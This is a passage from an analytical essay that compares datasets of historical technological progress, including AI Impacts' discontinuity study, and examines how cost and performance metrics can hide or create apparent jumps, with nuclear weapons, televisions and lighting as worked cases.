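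The duplicates also help in estimating measurement error, which Nagy and colleagues write that they can't directly quantify in their data. Where two compilers recorded the same product in the same year, the gap between their log changes gives at least a rough idea of how large the errors are.

### Shared origins and independent evidence

Nagy and colleagues argue that the biases in many independent series largely cancel out. This is a reasonable defense for their purpose, which was to compare forecasting formulas. A mistake in one series affects every formula they tested on it, and averaging over dozens of series reduces the influence of any one mistake.

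The argument depends on the series being independent, but the chemical series have more in common than their raw materials. They cover one group of industries, mostly or entirely in the United States, in overlapping decades. A recession, a change in the price of oil or a new tariff could move many of them in the same year. The compilers' methods also link the series. If a compiler used one deflator for 34 products and that deflator understates inflation by 1% in some year, all 34 series show 1% too little progress, and averaging them doesn't reduce the error.

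A standard formula shows how much evidence such links can remove. If N series are equally volatile and every pair has the same correlation ρ between their yearly changes, then the average of the N changes in a given year is only as precise as an average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent series. With the 39 improving chemicals and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight series. With a correlation of 0.3 it is about three. The true correlation is probably not the same for every pair, but a researcher can estimate it from the public data, using the years that the series have in common.

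Shared shocks make the estimated rate of jumps less certain, though not necessarily too high or too low. Suppose that each of the 574 yearly changes in the chemical series has a 1% chance of being a jump, so that 5.7 jumps are expected. If the jumps are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 0.3%, and a database without any would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If instead jumps come only from industry-wide events that each affect ten chemicals, the expected number is still 5.7, but the chance of seeing none is 56%, so a database without any would be very weak evidence of a lower rate.

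The published statistical tests don't allow for this. Nagy and colleagues treat the errors in each data set as independent of those in the others. Farmer and Lafond generate each technology's shocks separately in their simulated data sets, so no simulated recession affects all the chemicals at once. Their margins of error are therefore probably too narrow, though it's hard to say by how much. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen provide some reassurance. They found that even within one company, costs fell at different rates for different chemicals, largely because of projects specific to each product.

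Pooling also can't remove a bias that most of the series share from the start. As Lafond and colleagues point out, the database consists of experience curves that researchers found in the literature, which aren't a representative sample of products. Pooling removes random errors from an average, but not from a count of jumps. One wrong aluminum price creates a false fall and a false rise, which cancel out in the drift, but a researcher who counts sudden falls still counts the false one. Adding more series of the same quality would add more false jumps along with the real ones.

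## Comparing the other collections

The Santa Fe series consist mostly of yearly prices for chemicals, metals and a few electronic components. Other researchers have collected records of how well technologies perform, and some have gathered cases specifically to learn how common jumps are. Their results seem to conflict. Two researchers at MIT saw no jumps in more than a century of computing and energy technology. A group of marketing scholars described progress as a staircase, with flat stretches between sudden steps. AI Impacts found 88 jumps in 38 trends. Most of the disagreement comes from how each group chose its cases and what it counted as abrupt.

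### Performance records compiled at MIT

Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee wanted measures of progress that would still apply after one technology replaced another, so they built each series around a function, such as storing information, rather than a device. Their series for calculation runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to modern supercomputers. They first applied this approach to information technology, in 2006, and produced the six series that the Santa Fe website later offered.

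They then turned to energy. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, use eight metrics:

- for storage, the watt-hours that a device holds per liter, per kilogram and per dollar;
- for transmission, the power carried multiplied by the distance, both on its own and per dollar;
- for engines, motors and turbines, the watts they deliver per liter, per kilogram and per dollar.

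Most of these data run from the middle or late nineteenth century to 2005, although storage costs begin only after 1945. Koh and Magee gave the most weight to figures that appeared in several sources, and they preferred journals that reported regularly on a technology over one-off articles. Reliable cost figures for power lines were so scarce that they had to estimate some.

They found roughly exponential improvement everywhere, at 19% to 37% a year for information technology and 3% to 13% a year for energy. They also reported an "absence of capability discontinuities" in both fields, even when a new technology displaced an old one. For example, lithium batteries overtook lead-acid batteries in energy per kilogram without a visible break in the trend.

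This is weaker evidence against jumps than it sounds, because Koh and Magee seem to have judged smoothness from graphs without measuring departures from the trend in years of progress. If a metric improves by 3% a year, ten years of extra progress is a gain of only 34%. On a logarithmic chart whose vertical axis covers a factor of 1,000, that gain raises a point by about 4% of the chart's height, which is easy to mistake for noise. At 37% a year, ten years of extra progress is a 23-fold gain and would be hard to miss. So the graphs are fairly good evidence that the fastest information technologies had no moderate jumps, but they provide little evidence about slow energy technologies.

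The choice of cases also affects whether a collection shows jumps. Koh and Magee left out explosives, because it is hard to get useful work from them, and did not examine nuclear fission or fusion. Their data therefore exclude the jump that nuclear weapons made. These omissions were reasonable in a study of batteries, power lines and engines, but they mean the smooth trends do not describe energy technology as a whole.

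Magee's preferred metrics may also favor smooth trends. In his Santa Fe Institute talk *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) recommended metrics that divide an output by an input, such as watts per kilogram, partly because they simplify the patterns in the data. He cited more than 40 long-run cases of exponential improvement, at rates from about 1% to 45% a year. Such metrics suit a search for regular patterns, but a researcher who uses them will probably find fewer jumps than one who uses whatever metrics people cared about at the time.

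### Testing for a constant rate

Koh and Magee had assumed that each information technology metric improved at a constant exponential rate. Nagy and colleagues tested this assumption in 2011 with a more flexible curve:

log y(t) = (1/λ) log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is performance in year t, α and β set the level and pace of progress, and ε(t) is the error. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes the straight line α + βt, which is exponential growth at a constant rate. If λ is negative, growth speeds up, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. With λ = −0.1, it shrinks by about seven years per century. The model also allows for similar errors in nearby years, since a record that is unusually good for its time tends to stay ahead of the curve for a while.

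In all six series λ was significantly below zero, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the constant rate. Taken literally, their accelerating curve reaches infinite performance on a definite date, which is physically impossible, so they tried other shapes, including two exponential trends that meet at a breakpoint. This shape also fitted significantly better than a single exponential in all six series. After a penalty for its extra parameters, it scored better than the accelerating curve in five of the six, but by margins too small to settle whether progress in computing sped up gradually or changed pace abruptly.

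A change in the pace of progress affects the size of any jump measured later, even though it is not a jump itself. Suppose a metric's doubling time shrinks steadily from ten years in 1900 to two years in 2000. Performance then doubles about 20 times during the century, or once every five years on average. In 2001 someone sets a record eight times as high as the previous year's. That is three doublings, which would take about 15 years at the century's average rate but only six at the latest rate. Subtracting the year that passed puts the record 14 years ahead of the trend in the first case and 5 in the second, so it counts as either a moderate jump or no jump. Researchers who use long data series like these should therefore report which years they used to calculate the earlier rate.

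### From single functions to 28 domains

Magee later built a broader collection. According to MIT News, he noticed that many technologies were improving more slowly than computer chips and began gathering measures of them. For each technology, he chose the metrics that best represented productivity and then compiled the data.

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) reports results for 28 technological domains. A domain is a group of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific knowledge. The collection has 71 metrics, an average of two to three per domain, so a user can sometimes check whether an apparent jump appears in more than one metric. Performance in these domains tends to improve exponentially, but at widely varying rates. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* tries to explain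 this pattern by how inventors combine ideas.

These researchers mainly wanted to know why some technologies improve faster than others. Magee and colleagues compared tracking improvement over time with tracking it against measures of effort, such as cumulative production. Benson's *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics* compares the improvement rates of 28 domains with features of their patents. Both comparisons need only one average rate per domain, which can hide a jump completely. A metric that improved tenfold over 40 years has the same average rate whether it improved steadily or made all its progress in one year. Counting jumps requires the dated measurements behind the rates.

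The domains are more varied than the products in the Santa Fe data, but they cover only a small part of technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) found that just over 30 domains had reliable measured rates, and that these accounted for less than 15% of US patents.

### Steps and waits

Marketing scholars have studied technological progress because companies have to decide which of several competing technologies to back. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found long periods without improvement, followed by sharp jumps. Many managers had expected a new technology to follow a smooth S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

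*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) is a later, larger study of 26 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer storage, screens, printers, data transfer and car batteries. The researchers chose these markets for their variety and long records rather than for abrupt progress, so the sample is less skewed toward jumps than AI Impacts' collection. One technology had only one observation, so the analysis covers 25. The researchers found usable data for 804 of 901 technology-years (a technology-year is one technology in one year). The oldest technology, the galvanic cell, dates from 1780, and the data end in 2009.

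Each series records the best product on sale that used a particular technology, judged by the attribute buyers cared about most. Cathode-ray and liquid-crystal screens therefore have separate series, whereas Koh and Magee combined competing technologies that served the same function. Sood and colleagues count any improvement, however small, as a step. Their model, Step And Wait, treats the size of the next step and the wait before it as random, with typical values that differ between technologies.

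The Step And Wait model predicted the last five years of each series with a median error of 0.20 on the log scale, compared with 0.45 for an exponential trend. Adding information such as a technology's age and its number of competitors cut the model's error to 0.13. Simply assuming that performance would not change gave a median error of 0.24, lower than any of the exponential or S-shaped curves. The accuracy of this no-change forecast is good evidence that these technologies often went several years without improving.

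The following table gives the model's average step and wait for six of the technologies.

| Technology | Metric | Average step (log scale) | Same step as a multiple | Average wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamp | Lumens per watt | 0.11 | 1.12 | 19.7 |
| Galvanic cell | Watt-hours per kilogram | 0.34 | 1.40 | 5.7 |
| Magnetic storage | Bytes per square inch | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.3 |
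| Liquid-crystal screen | Pixels per square inch | 0.50 | 1.65 | 3.3 |
| Inkjet printer | Dots per square inch | 0.91 | 2.48 | 2.2 |
| Fiber optics | Megabits per second | 2.19 | 8.94 | 1.9 |

A step is not the same thing as a jump. If a technology improves by J on the log scale every T years, its earlier rate is J/T. The formula for jump size then gives

D = J / (J/T) − T = 0

for an ordinary step after an ordinary wait. A technology could improve in steps forever without producing a single jump. It gets ahead of its trend only when a step is unusually large or comes unusually soon.

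How large an improvement must be, or how soon it must come, to produce a jump depends on the technology. If an average improvement in incandescent lamps came after 5 years instead of 20, it would be a jump of almost 15 years, although the new lamp would give only 12% more light per watt. Fiber optics usually improves about every two years, and an improvement that came after the usual wait would have to make it a million times faster to put it ten years ahead of its trend.

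The steps are also compatible with the smooth trends that Koh and Magee saw. Magnetic storage gains about 42% every 15 months, and those gains look like a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart covering a century. The two collections probably describe much the same progress at different scales.

Some of the flat stretches may contain unrecorded progress. Sood and colleagues assume that companies announce every improvement and that nothing improves between steps. They also follow only one attribute, so a battery that became cheaper or safer without storing more energy per kilogram would show no progress. But long plateaus also appear in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), which presents eleven series with 18 plateaus, separated by periods of progress that lasted 20 years on average. These are selected examples identified by eye, so they show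 that plateaus can last for decades but not how common they are.

### Trends chosen because a jump seemed likely

AI Impacts began by asking how easy it is to find large jumps, a question the other groups had not asked. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made such jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good examples, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt rises. They then looked for data on the suggestions one at a time, and about fifty remain unexamined or unfinished. They followed no formal procedure for choosing cases.

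The result is a mixed set of 38 trends in 21 areas, including the speed of Atlantic crossings, bridge length, the strength of chess programs and deaths from syphilis. Some trends cover only a few years, while the records for building height go back thousands of years. The table shows what the researchers found.

| | All jumps of at least 10 years | Large jumps | Robust jumps | Large and robust jumps |
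|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

More than three-quarters of the jumps are not robust. For instance, book production in Western Europe has four large jumps, but its data points are 50 or 100 years apart and the trend is noisy. The 14 large and robust jumps are therefore much better evidence than the full set of 39 large jumps.

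Ten events caused those 14 jumps.

| Event | Date | Metric | Jump size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
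| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

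The number of jumps exceeds the number of events because AI Impacts sometimes tracked several versions of one metric. The pyramid counts three times, for three measures of height. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight counts twice because it set records for both passengers and military cargo. For someone who wants independent cases, the ten events are a better starting point than the jumps.

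Even these ten are not a varied sample, since four of them involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains why this metric is likely to jump. Airplanes improved gradually for 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but none of that progress affected the metric until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean without stopping. By then planes were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. If the original Wright Flyer had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. The speed of crossing the Atlantic really did jump, but without a matching jump in the speed of aircraft.

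Whether the telegraph counts as a jump also depends on the metric. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015 in bandwidth multiplied by distance, which measures how much information a system can carry and how far. This agrees with the smooth trends Koh and Magee reported for communication. But the first transatlantic cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years in the speed of a short message. The cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

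AI Impacts found that trends had an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per year, or one per thousand years, and that these jumps made up 1.4% of new data points. Among the 12 trends with at least one such jump, the figures were 0.002 per year and 4.9%. A separate estimate that pools all years of all metrics is only about 0.02% a year, but thousands of years with poor early data strongly influence it.

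People are most likely to quote the share of trends with a large robust jump, 32%. Because of how AI Impacts chose its cases, this share is at best an upper limit for trends in general. The limit is not strict, because the researchers did not study every trend over its whole history and may have missed some jumps, but this probably matters less than how the cases were chosen.

The project raised Grace's estimate of how common jumps are, partly because the team found many where it wasn't looking for them. Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed their rate of progress sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. If that pattern holds up, a jump is often the beginning of a faster trend. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap could come from the way AI Impacts identifies trends, since it judges both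 jumps and new rates from the same few data points.

### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

Using a list that other people made for a different purpose is one way to avoid choosing technologies because they had jumps. Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had included a jump. He decided that 19 had one, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called the jump big for 12 technologies, or 24% of the 50.

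Sempere does not define "big" in years, and most of his judgments are not based on a data series. This let him include technologies that nobody had measured, which the other collections leave out, but it also means that his count depends on one person's impressions. He suspected that his interest in jumps had made him see too many.

To compare his figure with AI Impacts' results, he guessed that a third of his 12 big jumps would prove large and robust if studied closely. That gives 4 out of 50, or 8%, although he thought the test for robustness was too strict. It excludes the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press, for example, because the earlier price data are ambiguous. He also estimated that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so each year. He based this on an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology,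 whichever was later.

A researcher from AI Impacts tested the guess of one third against the eight cases that the two projects had in common. Sempere had judged seven of them to be plausible big jumps. AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all of them large and robust, so the right fraction might be three-sevenths. But the researcher pointed out that some items on the list, such as robotics, are whole fields, while others, such as condoms, are single products. A broad field contains many technologies and may well include a jump even if jumps are rare in each of them. The rate for a single technology would then be considerably lower than Sempere's figure.

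Sempere replied, correctly, that eight cases were too few to distinguish three-sevenths from one third. He also divided his list into broad and narrow technologies and found big jumps in 24% of each group, which corresponds to 5 of 21 broad technologies and 7 of 29 narrow ones. This comparison is less convincing because it could easily miss a large difference. With 5 out of 21, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 47%.

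Another critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival research and enough variables to choose from, anyone can find a measure on which a development looks gradual. The critic thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for other people, as the arrival of large ships was for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not gone looking for gradual measures. He had counted radar as a jump, for instance, even though engineers improved it through several versions during World War II. He added that if he had explained away some jumps, the true share would be even higher than 24%. This is a fair defense of the count, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty that the telegraph illustrates.

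Sempere also roughly estimated a 30% chance of a large and robust jump in AI, partly because he thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might have been one in 2020. Critics replied that GPT-3 had followed an established relationship between a model's size and its performance. Sempere answered that OpenAI had spent more, and built a much larger model sooner, than he had expected. That would make GPT-3 a surprise more about investment than about technology. He acknowledged that he had not derived the 30% in a principled way, so it has much less support than his count of the 50 technologies.

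### The collections side by side

The results in the table below measure different things, so averaging them or treating them as rival estimates of one number would be a mistake. AI Impacts' 32% is a share of trends that seemed likely to jump, while Sempere's 24% is a share of technologies and fields on a general list. The results for the MIT and Santa Fe data are not jump rates.

The records compiled by Koh and Magee and by Sood and colleagues are probably the most useful addition to the Santa Fe data for a new count of jumps. Both contain dated performance measurements, and neither group chose its cases because they showed jumps. Their main weakness is that they cover only a handful of functions and markets.

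| Collection | How the compilers chose cases | What it measures | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Fe cost series, as used by Farmer and Lafond | Took cost series they could find | Unit cost of 66 technologies | 1929–2013 | 53 improved significantly; little evidence of extreme shocks |
| Information technology series: Koh and Magee, reanalyzed by Nagy and colleagues | Picked three basic functions and kept only records | Six performance metrics | Mostly from the 1800s to the early 2000s | 19–37% a year, with the rate increasing over time |
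| Energy series: Koh and Magee | Picked the same three functions for energy | Eight performance metrics | Mostly from the mid-to-late 1800s to 2005 | 3–13% a year, with no visible jumps |
| Technological domains: Magee and colleagues | Selected metrics case by case | 71 metrics in 28 domains | Varies by domain | Exponential improvement at widely varying rates |
| Step And Wait data: Sood and colleagues | Picked six varied markets with long records | Main performance attribute of 25 technologies | 1780–2009 | Flat periods broken by steps |
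| Jump investigation: AI Impacts | Followed up suggestions of likely jumps | 38 trends in 21 areas, mostly performance | From a few years to thousands | 32% of trends had a large robust jump |
| Sempere's list | Used a general Wikipedia list | One person's judgment of 50 technologies | Whole history of each technology | 24% had a big jump |

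## Checking whether a series tracks cost or performance

A technology can jump in performance without jumping in cost, so anyone counting jumps has to know what each series measures and whether its unit stayed the same.

Most series in the Santa Fe data track cost because companies have to set prices to sell anything, and governments collect those prices to measure inflation and set tariffs. To record performance, someone has to choose an attribute and test devices for it year after year. Farmer and Lafond write that they used unit cost simply because they had data on it and could compare it across technologies. A 10% fall in cost means much the same for benzene as for transistors, but no common scale relates the purity of benzene to the speed of a transistor.

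The comparison works only if the unit doesn't change, and Farmer and Lafond say such units are hard to find throughout technological forecasting. Electricity is one of their better cases because a kilowatt-hour is the same in any decade, but even its price has come to include the cost of making power stations cleaner and safer. They wanted to correct for changes in quality, but that would have taken too much work, and dropping every questionable series would have left them with little data. They argue that better units could only have improved their forecasts. That is reasonable for forecasting, but it doesn't help someone counting jumps, because a change in the unit can hide a jump or create one.

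### How a performance jump disappears from unit cost

The relation between the two kinds of metric is

log change in cost of performance = log change in price per unit − log change in performance per unit

Suppose a company replaces a $100 battery with a $110 battery that stores four times as much energy. The natural log of the price per battery rises by 0.095, while the log of the price per kilowatt-hour of storage falls by 1.291. If the log price of storage had been falling by 0.05 a year and the change took one year, the new battery is a jump of almost 25 years beyond the trend in a series that tracks price per kilowatt-hour, but a slight step backwards in a series that tracks price per battery.

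Dividing price by performance solves this problem only if the seller passes the gain on to buyers. If the company charges $400 for the new battery, the price per kilowatt-hour doesn't change, even though one battery now stores as much energy as four did before.

New technologies also tend to start out expensive. Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, report that gas and kerosene were expensive in their first years as lighting fuels in Britain but soon became cheaper than animal fat. Electricity was so expensive at first that it pushed up the average price of lighting fuel. A technology like this may improve gradually for years before it becomes cheaper than its rivals, and in that case its cost falls below theirs without a sudden drop.

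Industry averages spread a sudden improvement over several years. Suppose older lamps provide a given amount of light for $100 and a new lamp provides it for $20. Before the new lamp arrived, the cost of light had been falling by 0.08 a year on the log scale. If every buyer switched in the same year, the average would show a jump of 19 years. The table shows the result if buyers take five years to switch.

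| Year | New lamp's share of light sold | Average cost | Log change | Jump size in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $100 | | |
| 1 | 10% | $92 | −0.083 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 30% | $76 | −0.191 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 60% | $52 | −0.379 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 90% | $28 | −0.619 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100% | $20 | −0.336 | 3.2 |

No single year reaches the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump, even though the new lamp was five times as good as the old ones from the start.

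Finally, a compiler may treat a new technology as a different product and start a new series for it. The 2013 data encouraged this by requiring each series to keep the same functional unit. A series of transistor prices can't show how transistors compared with the vacuum tubes they replaced, and a series for monochrome televisions leaves out color. This is probably the main reason the chemical series miss jumps. Their units are very stable, since a pound of benzene is the same substance in any year, but a plastic that is much stronger than its predecessors gets its own series, with no earlier trend against which to measure the jump.

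### Price changes without technical progress

A cost series can also contain jumps that have no technical cause. Nagy and colleagues note that the cost of solar power rose in the years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive, and that industry experts expected the rise to be brief. When a materials shortage ends, the price falls quickly, which looks like progress.

Suppose a material makes up 20 cents of a product's $1.00 cost, and a shortage quadruples the material's price, raising the product's cost to $1.60. If the shortage ends within a year, the cost drops back to $1.00, a log change of −0.47. In a series with a drift of −0.04, that registers as a jump of almost 11 years without any new invention. A fall that only returns the price to an earlier level is therefore poor evidence of a jump in progress. Competition can have a similar effect by removing a markup, as in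 the pricing pattern that the Boston Consulting Group described. The price may then settle at a new low, so checking for a return to an earlier level won't catch it.

Raw materials and fuels are especially prone to such movements. Farmer and Lafond report that the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Because the trend is so flat, almost any sharp fall in the price of coal would convert into a jump of many decades. Prices can also rise because a product improves in a way that the unit doesn't measure. For example, a new safety system makes a nuclear plant better and its electricity more expensive, but a cost series includes only the added expense.

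### Nuclear weapons

The first atomic bombs are the clearest example of a jump that depends on the metric. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by the weight of TNT that would produce an equal explosion. Every earlier explosive in its data, from gunpowder onward, is within a factor of about three of TNT's energy, so progress was very slow for many centuries. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 7,000 years ahead of the exponential trend. It was still more than 3,000 years ahead of a linear trend, or of an exponential trend that leaves out gunpowder.

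The cost figures, in roughly 2014 dollars, look quite different.

| Explosive | Date | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT | 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs, cost of making one more | 1946 | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs, including development | 1946 | $111,000 |
| Planned US nuclear weapons | 2013 | $400 |

On these numbers, explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost slightly more than energy from TNT, and far more if the Manhattan Project's development costs are included. But the evidence is thin. The $16,800 figure rests on an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million. The conventional figures cover only the explosive material, while the nuclear ones include more of the weapon. AI Impacts also has no long-run price series for explosives, so it could not have measured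 a jump in cost even if one had happened. Nobody has shown that cost-effectiveness improved in 1945, though it may have.

The last row suggests that the cost later fell 42-fold, from $16,800 to $400 over 67 years, or about 5.6% a year on the log scale. This figure is very rough because some of the planned weapons may be refurbished old ones. If it is even approximately right, a jump in energy per kilogram was followed by decades of falling costs, and a cost series would show the progress but not the jump.

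The jump might reappear if cost included delivery. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) points out that one plane can carry an atomic bomb, while delivering the same energy in small bombs takes many planes, and that planes and crews seem to cost much more than the bombs they carry. If a plane can carry ten tons, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT takes 2,000 flights. The cost of delivering explosive energy to a target may have fallen abruptly in 1945, even though the cost of the energy itself did not.

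### Television sets

Farmer and Lafond give the television set as an example of a bad unit, because sets improved dramatically but each one still counts as one unit in the database. The drift of −0.07 in their monochrome series therefore leaves out any improvement in picture or reliability.

Government statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation. The United States began adjusting television prices with a hedonic model in January 1999, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Using a Hedonic Model to Adjust Television Prices*. A hedonic model is a regression that estimates how much each feature adds to a product's price. Suppose a $420 television replaces a $400 one, and the regression values its larger screen at an extra $60. The statisticians subtract the $60 from the new price and record a fall of $40, or 10%, instead of a rise of $20.

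The official price index for televisions fell by 94% between December 1997 and August 2015, or about 15% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The prices shoppers paid did not fall nearly as much. Sherwood News, discussing a later figure of 98%, notes that actual selling prices had not dropped by that amount. The hedonic model explains little of the difference, since its effect on the television index was rather small and went in both directions, according to *Alternative data sources for high-tech products in the CPI* (Brown and Smucker, 2024). An index that followed identical models from month to month, with no hedonic adjustment, would have fallen even faster.

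In a hypothetical example, a new set goes on sale every year for $500 and drops to $400 by the end of the year, when a better set replaces it at $500. The price of a typical set on sale has no trend, but an index that compares each model only with itself falls by 20% a year, or 93% over 12 years.

Neither method would show a jump in this market. If one year's new set were ten times as good as the last and still cost $500, the price per set wouldn't change, and the matched index would treat the set as one more replacement. A hedonic index could show the improvement, but only to the extent that the regression can estimate its value. That estimate comes from comparing sets with and without a feature, so there is little data when the feature is entirely new. Brown and Smucker warn that quality improvements nobody can measure bias an index upward. Even a perfect hedonic index would measure what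 buyers pay for sharper pictures rather than how much sharper the pictures are.

Such data could miss a lot of quality improvement, though how much is uncertain. Gordon (1990), in *Introduction and Summary of Findings*, built new price indexes for durable goods from sources such as mail-order catalogs and *Consumer Reports*, and adjusted television prices for energy use and repair records. From 1947 to 1983, Gordon's prices for consumer durables rose 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the official ones. *Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods* (2004) studies later price records for cars, televisions and other electronics. Because buyers moved to newer models even though these cost more, the paper infers that quality grew by at least 5.8% a year.

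Even steady improvement of this kind affects jump sizes, because it changes the drift. The electric range's recorded drift is −0.02, so halving the price in one year is a jump of 34 years. If ranges also improved by 0.015 a year in ways the price doesn't reflect, the same halving is a jump of only 19 years. Unrecorded improvements in quality can therefore exaggerate the jumps that a cost series shows and hide others completely. The date of any change in method also matters, because a series that starts adjusting for quality partway through may change slope at that point only because the method changed.

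### Lighting

Light is easier to measure because people want the same service from a candle as from a bulb. That service is measured in lumen-hours, and an ordinary household bulb produces about 800 in an hour. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, compared the price of light itself with a conventional price index based on the things people bought to produce it.

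The conventional price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992, according to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), while the price per lumen-hour fell sharply. Nordhaus found that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. Together these figures imply that the price of a lumen-hour fell to about one three-hundredth of its starting level. *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions* (Fouquet, 2017) puts Nordhaus's gap at only 25- to 750-fold, depending on the method. Nordhaus's own summary is the better source for his result, but the disagreement shows how much such a figure depends on the choice of conventional index.

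Fouquet's method is to divide the price of energy by the efficiency of the equipment that uses it:

price of light = price of fuel / light produced per unit of fuel

Fouquet and Pearson's British data cover both parts over time. The first two columns of figures are theirs, with prices in year-2000 pence, and the last column is one divided by the other.

| Year | Fuel price per kilowatt-hour | Lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour | Price of 1,000 lumen-hours |
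|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 25p | 36 | 694p |
| 1850 | 20p | 190 | 105p |
| 1900 | 6p | 500 | 12p |
| 1950 | 10p | 11,600 | 0.86p |
| 2000 | 4p | 25,000 | 0.16p |

Over two centuries the fuel became about six times cheaper and the light more than 4,000 times cheaper. *Seven centuries of energy services* similarly finds that British lighting cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. Between 1900 and 1950, light became about 14 times cheaper, but a fuel series would show technology getting worse, because fuel became two-thirds more expensive as homes switched to electricity.

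That difference in drift is enormous, but it isn't evidence of a jump. Light became cheaper by about 4.3% a year on the log scale from 1850 to 1900 and by 5.3% from 1900 to 1950, so the better unit shows fast progress at a fairly similar pace in both periods. Finer data might show abrupt changes within those decades, but Fouquet and Pearson caution against reading much into single years because they filled some gaps by interpolation. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the lamps, which makes expensive, efficient bulbs look better than they were.

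The maximum intensity of artificial light did jump. AI Impacts found that argon flashes, which are extremely bright and brief bursts of light, put it about 1,000 years ahead of its trend. The flashes had no visible effect on the cost of lighting a house. Lighting therefore seems to get worse for half a century if the series tracks fuel prices, to improve rapidly and fairly steadily if it tracks the price of light, and to jump about 1,000 years ahead if it tracks the brightest source.

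### Jumps by type of metric

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends into categories that help distinguish cost from performance. A feature is a desirable characteristic that falls well short of a technology's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy comes close to measuring that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day with a cotton gin. A value proxy approximates a technology's overall value, and this category includes cost measures such as the real price of books. AI Impacts also separated basic physical quantities, which it calls technical, from the properties of usable products.

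| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Trends with a jump | Large jumps | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 13 | 32 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

There is some evidence that jumps become less common as a metric gets closer to what people want, but it doesn't follow that cost series hide most jumps. Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 product features and 2 of 6 performance proxies. If jumps were equally common in both groups, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Large jumps appeared in 11 of the 16 product features and none of the 6 performance proxies, a split with about a 1% probability under the same assumption.

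These calculations treat the trends as independent, which they aren't. Two measures of Royal Navy ship size contribute 17 jumps, and four measures of structure height contribute five to eight each, so ships and structures probably account for at least half of the 73. All 17 naval jumps disappear if the trend is hyperbolic. The trends also cover very different lengths of time, and a record that goes back to the pyramids has had more opportunities to jump than one that covers a few decades.

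The finding that the performance proxies have no large jumps depends partly on how two early cotton gins are treated. The gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than 1,000 years each in cotton cleaned per person per day. AI Impacts suspects that these jumps appear only because earlier machines are unknown, and it seems to have left them out of the count. That is sensible, but the group has only six trends, so a different decision about one of them would noticeably weaken the contrast.

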